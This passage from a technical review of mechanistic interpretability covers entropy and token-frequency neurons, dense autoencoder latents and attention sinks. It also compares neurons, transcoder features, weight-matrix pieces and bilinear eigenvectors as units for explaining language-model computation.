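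The model without normalisation was also overconfident. Its average prediction entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. Across the four GPT-2 sizes, models without normalisation had a loss on filtered text only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best model with it, so these models can do nearly as well without this way of regulating confidence.

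### What the six neurons respond to

One of the six, neuron 2378, seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. Capping its activation at its average slightly lowered the loss on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted correctly, but greatly raised it on some tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the text misspells "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model gives "otherapy" a high probability, and the neuron fires strongly, which limits the loss.

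The model also becomes very confident on repeated text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* tested GPT-2 Small on passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Fixing neuron 2378's activation at its average over the original passage lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on the copy by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for naturally repeated phrases. Part of the neuron's input comes indirectly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Making the strongest of these heads attend only to the first token of the text cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4.

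All six neurons write into about a dozen dimensions, but they are not interchangeable. Neuron 2870 fires mainly at the start of a repetition, when it is still uncertain whether the text will continue as before. Removing the increased activity of neurons 584 and 2123 made the model slightly less confident, so on repeated text these two neurons raise its confidence instead of lowering it.

### Token-frequency neurons

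The token-frequency neurons described earlier share an output direction that W_U reads well. To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through this direction, the researchers removed the neuron, restored the logits' original component along the direction, and checked how much of the change in loss this undid. They found similar neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small, although in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a larger effect on how far predictions were from the token frequencies.

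The sign of a neuron's output along this direction can be misleading. Neuron 417 in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet it moves predictions closer to the token frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

The neuron made the model less confident on ordinary tokens it predicted correctly, but more confident on repeated passages. Perhaps making rare tokens more likely helps when the passage being copied contains them, though the study does not test this.

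### Autoencoder features and attention sinks

Units other than neurons also use the barely read space. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction has a unit, called a latent, that ideally is active on only a few inputs. Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers often suspected that these dense latents were artefacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Almost no dense latents appeared, so the original ones reflected something in the model.

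At layer 25, only 0.4% of the latents were substantially aligned with the last ten singular directions of W_U, but these made up 40% of the dense latents. The model had rarely seen most of their top tokens in training, so those tokens are little help in working out what the latents do. Removing one of these latents from the residual stream changed the output entropy far more than removing random latents did, and freezing the normalisation made the change considerably smaller. The removed latent has a partner with nearly the opposite direction. A latent cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two of them to represent both ends of a single line, and counting latents therefore overstates the number of directions in use.

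Other latents in the same space had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of them may carry a signal for attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive much of a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to copy. Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) had already linked this space to attention sinks. According to Xu's summary of that work, removing the bottom singular directions of W_U at intermediate layers raises the loss by disturbing attention sinks. Directions that hardly affect the logits are convenient for passing signals between layers, because later attention heads can read the signals without the signals directly favouring any token.

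### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

Because entropy neurons respond to repetition, Tighidet and colleagues asked whether they suppress copying. Each prompt states a false claim and then repeats its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", recall "France" or answer something else. The researchers selected neurons by low logit variance and high ρ, but dropped the requirement of large output weights because in Llama-3-8B, neurons that meet the first two criteria often have smaller output vectors than other neurons.

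Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages changed the kind of answer in 0.1–1.0% of prompts. The effect was small, but in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B it was larger than for at least 98% of random neuron sets of the same size. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, it was larger than for 91% and 92.5% of random sets, respectively.

The paper concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but its results only partly support this. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons turned 6.2% of answers that had been neither copied nor recalled into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Recalled answers are a better test of a conflict between context and memory. Ablating entropy neurons turned these into copies more often than ablating random neurons in only two of the five models, Phi-1.5 (0.4% against 0.2%) and Mistral-7B (2.2% against 0.6%), and less often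 in the other three.

In Llama and Mistral, the switched answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects, not from a loss of confidence alone. The models always output their most probable token, and because the final normalisation in these two has no bias, rescaling the logits never changes which token that is.

### Where to cut the spectrum

Neurons can therefore use directions at the bottom of the spectrum to change s, and these directions can also separate the few tokens that are plausible in a context. Xu tested the second possibility with s held fixed, by taking the difference between the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens. If this difference pointed in a random direction, 5% of its squared length would lie in the bottom 5% of directions. The actual share was several times that on average.

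The Qwen3 models help to separate the directions that W_U reads weakly from those it erases. Their few near-zero directions make up about 40% of the squared length of the change that Xu made in the bottom band. When Xu left these directions out and compared changes of equal length, the effect on the prediction rose from about 4 to about 8 times that of random changes. The direct effect therefore came from the weakly read directions.

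To rank directions by their effect, Xu estimates how much the prediction would change if one replaced the state's component along direction k with its average:

importance of k = average over texts of ½ σ_k² c_k² Var_p(u_k)

Here c_k is how far the state is from its average along the direction, and u_k is the direction's pattern over the tokens. The variance weights each token by its probability. A large difference in u_k between plausible tokens can therefore outweigh a small σ_k. When Xu removed a fifth of the directions, choosing them by this ranking raised the loss by 0.28 to 1.42 nats less than choosing them by singular value. The two rankings agreed on at most 27% of the directions to remove.

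However, the formula treats s as fixed, so it gives a direction with σ_k = 0 no importance, even if entropy neurons depend on it. The choice of which matrix to truncate also matters. In the four-token example, removing the third direction from W_U leaves the stream's length unchanged and lowers the probability of A from 59% to 52%. Removing what neuron 6 writes along that direction instead raises the probability to 89%.

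A truncated W_L therefore reliably describes only the main direct effects. Before treating the rest as unimportant, one should remove it from the layer's output and measure the change in the predicted probabilities, once with s fixed and once with s recomputed. If the prediction changes only when s is recomputed, the discarded part acts through the normalisation. If it also changes with s fixed, the truncation has removed logit differences between tokens that affect the prediction.

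## Choosing the unit of explanation when neurons overlap

Reducing W_L to its main directions gives a short list of what a layer writes. An explanation of the layer must also identify the parts that write it, and when neurons overlap, the choice of parts affects what the explanation misses.

Ranking neurons individually can obscure the combined effect of a group. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a logit and 50 others add 0.1 each. The one neuron ranks first, although the 50 together add five times as much. A cutoff can remove such a group entirely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how a Llama model names state capitals, keeping only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logit value. That cutoff would exclude 50 neurons that contributed 0.4% each, even though together they would supply a fifth of the total.

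Overlap also lets several circuits (sets of parts that reproduce a behaviour) pass the same test. After "an", two of Llama's six vowel neurons do almost as well as all six. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pieces of weight matrices, which are described later in this section. Its small language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". With everything else switched off, a circuit of six pieces gives 0.895 and a circuit of 150 gives 1.000. The six worked only because the pieces that favour other words were off. When an optimiser switched the other pieces back on, fully or partly, in whatever combination did the most damage, the probability fell below 0.0005 for the six and to 0.443 for the 150.

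This stricter test handles cancellation well, because it counts both parts as important when they can be removed together but not separately. It does not determine which of two substitutes to name. If either of two neurons is enough, a circuit containing only one of them passes whatever happens to the other, so the explanation should mention both.

Labels read from output weights fit too many neurons. In the modular addition network, all 44 neurons of frequency 14 would get the same label. But these neurons fire on different inputs, and the network needs that variety to approximate the integral that gives the answer.

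### Single neurons

Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons it takes to explain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured the logit difference m between the two verbs and scored each circuit C by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the value for the full model, m(C) is the value when everything outside the circuit is set to its average, and m(∅) is the value when the circuit is too. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit set to its average and the rest left unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

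Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons". Each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of hidden neurons, and circuits made of them had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of hidden activations. Sparse autoencoder features still did somewhat better than hidden neurons when the parts were chosen by integrated gradients, which averages gradients between two inputs. The gap closed with RelP, which takes one gradient through a version of the model with locally linear approximations of its nonlinearities. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

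The completeness score is more informative about redundancy. With many substitutes outside the circuit, or strong self-repair, the model would have kept much of its preference for the right verb after losing the 200 neurons.

Using neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, whereas an autoencoder circuit may include the autoencoder's error as one of its parts. But a small set of neurons can still need many connections. Reaching a faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

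The neurons still need to be grouped. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons above their cutoff. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. These tests support the labels, but the six groups cover only 9% of the circuit's neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons partly because they were easy to describe.

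### Directions within a neuron

A neuron can also promote several unrelated sets of tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduces ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weight vector w into directions with clearer meanings. The method rotates w into a new vector v, computes its effect on the logits, z = W_U v, and minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme and most are close to the average. The first term therefore favours directions that strongly affect a few tokens, while the rest of the formula keeps v close to w. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens it affects most and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. The idea of using kurtosis came from neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons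 from the same layers.

In the test of the directions, a language model described each one and wrote texts that did or did not match the description. A direction passed if its neuron fired more strongly on the matching texts. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best autoencoder baseline and 0.25 for a random one. The scores in Gemma-2-2B were lower, at 0.46 and 0.47 in the two layers tested, but still above the baselines.

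ROTATE decomposes each neuron separately, so it does not group neurons that overlap. It could still help find partial overlap. If two neurons each write three equally strong, perpendicular directions and have one in common, their output vectors have a cosine similarity of only 1/3, but the shared direction should appear in both decompositions.

ROTATE's objective is a poor fit for some shared directions. A cosine pattern over the answers, as in modular addition, has a kurtosis of 1.5, half that of a normal distribution, so ROTATE would steer away from the patterns that matter in that network. It is better suited to neurons that promote particular words than to neurons that shift the whole vocabulary.

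### Learned features

Each autoencoder latent, which most papers call a feature, has an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it writes. If two features have the same encoder vector and bias, adding their decoder vectors merges them into one, as with duplicate neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that training encourages this merging because it penalises having many active features. The usual training objective has no such penalty for features with similar decoder vectors but different encoder vectors.

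They looked for this kind of overlap in more than 600 autoencoders, counting two features as redundant if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The encoder vectors of redundant pairs had an average similarity of 0.428 among the quarter of features with the largest average share of the total activation, compared with 0.661 among the other three quarters. Features in that top quarter also had more redundant partners, with a median of 1.64 times the average for all active features.

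In one pair from an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder similarity is 0.741 and their encoder similarity is 0.207. In the sample they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector to the model at positions where neither feature was active, and the two vectors raised the logit of the word "aim" by an average of 0.56 and 0.61.

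They call this pattern feature sharding. Only 21.5% of feature pairs with similar decoder vectors showed it, meaning that the two features were active at largely separate positions. But it shows that replacing neurons with learned features does not always remove output overlap, so a label based on a decoder vector has the same weakness as one based on a neuron's output weights.

Transcoders are also learned dictionaries, but they approximate an MLP layer, predicting its output from its input with a few active features at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the layers they approximate. Many features were close copies of a neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half or more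 of all feature activations.

The copies were also the most reproducible part of the dictionary. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random seeds. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The copies accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs.

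Transcoders can learn different features yet reconstruct a layer's output about equally well. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. We therefore cannot tell from reconstruction accuracy alone whether either transcoder contains the model's real units.

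Transcoders do have advantages. The chosen transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right pair for 75.6% of 1,500 specific word pairs, whereas single neurons almost never did. In another example, three neurons with mixed meanings responded to the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself uses such combinations.

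Llama's addition neurons show that a group of neurons can keep its structure when the units are transcoder features. Most of the transcoder features that write to the addition subspace are copies of the 28 neurons. Removing these copies' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, about as much as removing the neurons themselves.

### Pieces of the weight matrices

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights instead of the activations. They write each matrix as a sum of pieces, here for W_out:

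W_out ≈ p_1 q_1ᵀ + p_2 q_2ᵀ + …

Each piece computes one number, q_c · a, from the neuron activations a and writes that multiple of p_c. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but these pieces need not be orthogonal and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any input and the others removable in any combination. A 67-million-parameter model decomposed this way used about 205 of its roughly 10,000 active pieces at each position.

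Within a piece, the method groups neurons that share an output direction. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, a W_out piece takes a weighted sum over many neurons. In the modular addition network, two pieces could capture nearly everything that the neurons of one frequency contribute to the logits. These pieces would summarise what the group computes but would not show how neurons with different phases produce it.

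Sharing an output direction is not enough to put neurons in the same piece, however. Two pieces that write along the same p can always combine:

p q_1ᵀ + p q_2ᵀ = p (q_1 + q_2)ᵀ

The training objective penalises pieces that are important too often, which discourages merging pieces that serve different inputs. Whether pieces merge therefore depends on whether they are used together as well as on what they output. In layer 2 of the model, six W_out pieces all help to complete emoticons such as ":)", so an explanation of how the model completes emoticons would have to group them.

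The pieces also reproduce the model imperfectly. Keeping only the pieces marked as important on each input raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Each neuron's activation may also still depend nonlinearly on all the pieces that feed into it. A preliminary measurement suggests that most pairs of pieces interact weakly through the nonlinearity, but one of the four layers had many strong interactions.

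### Starting from the output direction

For one kind of layer, an exact method begins with the output direction and works back to the inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated MLPs without the nonlinear function, so that neuron i multiplies two projections of the input, (g_i · x)(h_i · x), and writes the product times w_i. For any output direction t, the layer's total output along t is

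xᵀQx, where Q = Σ (t · w_i) g_i h_iᵀ

The matrix Q includes every neuron that writes along t. Making it symmetric, which doesn't change the output, allows an eigendecomposition:

xᵀQx = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

The eigenvectors v_k show which input directions matter for t, and the eigenvalues λ_k show how much and with which sign.

Suppose three neurons compute x_1², x_2² and 2x_1x_2 and all write along t. No two are duplicates, since each reads the input differently. But their sum is (x_1 + x_2)², so Q has a single nonzero eigenvalue and one neuron could replace all three. In the earlier ReLU example, by contrast, all three neurons were needed. A bilinear layer with d inputs never needs more than d neurons for one output direction, so the number of output directions does limit how many neurons the layer needs.

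Casper's contest also included an image classifier that answers "true" if a picture resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and took the difference between the two output logits as t. They found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. This result shows what can be seen in a bilinear network, but the method doesn't work on Casper's original network, so it couldn't have solved the original puzzle.

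In deeper language models, one first needs to know which output directions matter. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which brings back the dependence on data and the problem of redundant features. In three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors predicted the activation of most features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. This approximation is useful but leaves out part of the computation.

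For Llama and similar models, the matrix Q is not exact. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that gated neurons are approximately bilinear when strongly active, so the approach might work there as an approximation.

### Simplifying first or leaving the neurons alone

Some researchers would remove redundancy from the weights before interpreting anything. They argue that the weights can change along some directions, called degenerate directions, without changing the loss. Two duplicate neurons allow such changes because only the sum of their output vectors matters, so a label based on one vector describes an arbitrary split of that sum.

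Bilinear layers provide another exact case. Swapping a neuron's two projections changes g hᵀ into h gᵀ but leaves its output the same, so identical computations might look different. Making Q symmetric removes this difference. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across image classifiers trained separately on handwritten digits, so they seem fairly reproducible.

The argument is weaker when overlap is approximate, as most overlap in trained networks is. A direction can look unimportant because the test data never use it, because another neuron can compensate for its removal, or because it acts through the normalisation. Removing it produces a simpler network, but an explanation of that network may fail on new inputs or after a later intervention.

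One reason to keep neurons as the unit of explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Researchers can also remove or edit neurons without first training a dictionary, whose features can change with the random seed. However, explanations based on neurons are longer and often include dozens of neurons that do related things.

Exact redundancies are safe to remove before interpretation. It is better to group approximately redundant neurons than to delete them, and to record each group's members so that others can test the grouping.

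### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Unit to start with | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if someone removes or edits this neuron? | The neuron | Also remove its likely substitutes |
| Which parts produce this prediction? | A circuit of neurons | Switch the excluded parts back on in different combinations |
| Why does this neuron promote unrelated words? | Directions within the neuron | Check separately for patterns over the whole vocabulary |
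| Does anything in the layer respond to this specific phrase? | Transcoder features | Train a second dictionary from another seed |
| Which parts of the weights work together? | Pieces of the weight matrices | Measure how well the pieces reproduce the model |
| Why does the model prefer one answer to another? | The output direction between the two answers | Check what makes each contributing neuron fire |

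Answering questions about shared output directions usually requires two of these units. A direct approach is to choose the output direction, collect the neurons that write along it, and then compare when they fire. Starting from communities of neurons that are influential on the same prompts is also possible but less direct, because neurons in the same community may write in different directions.
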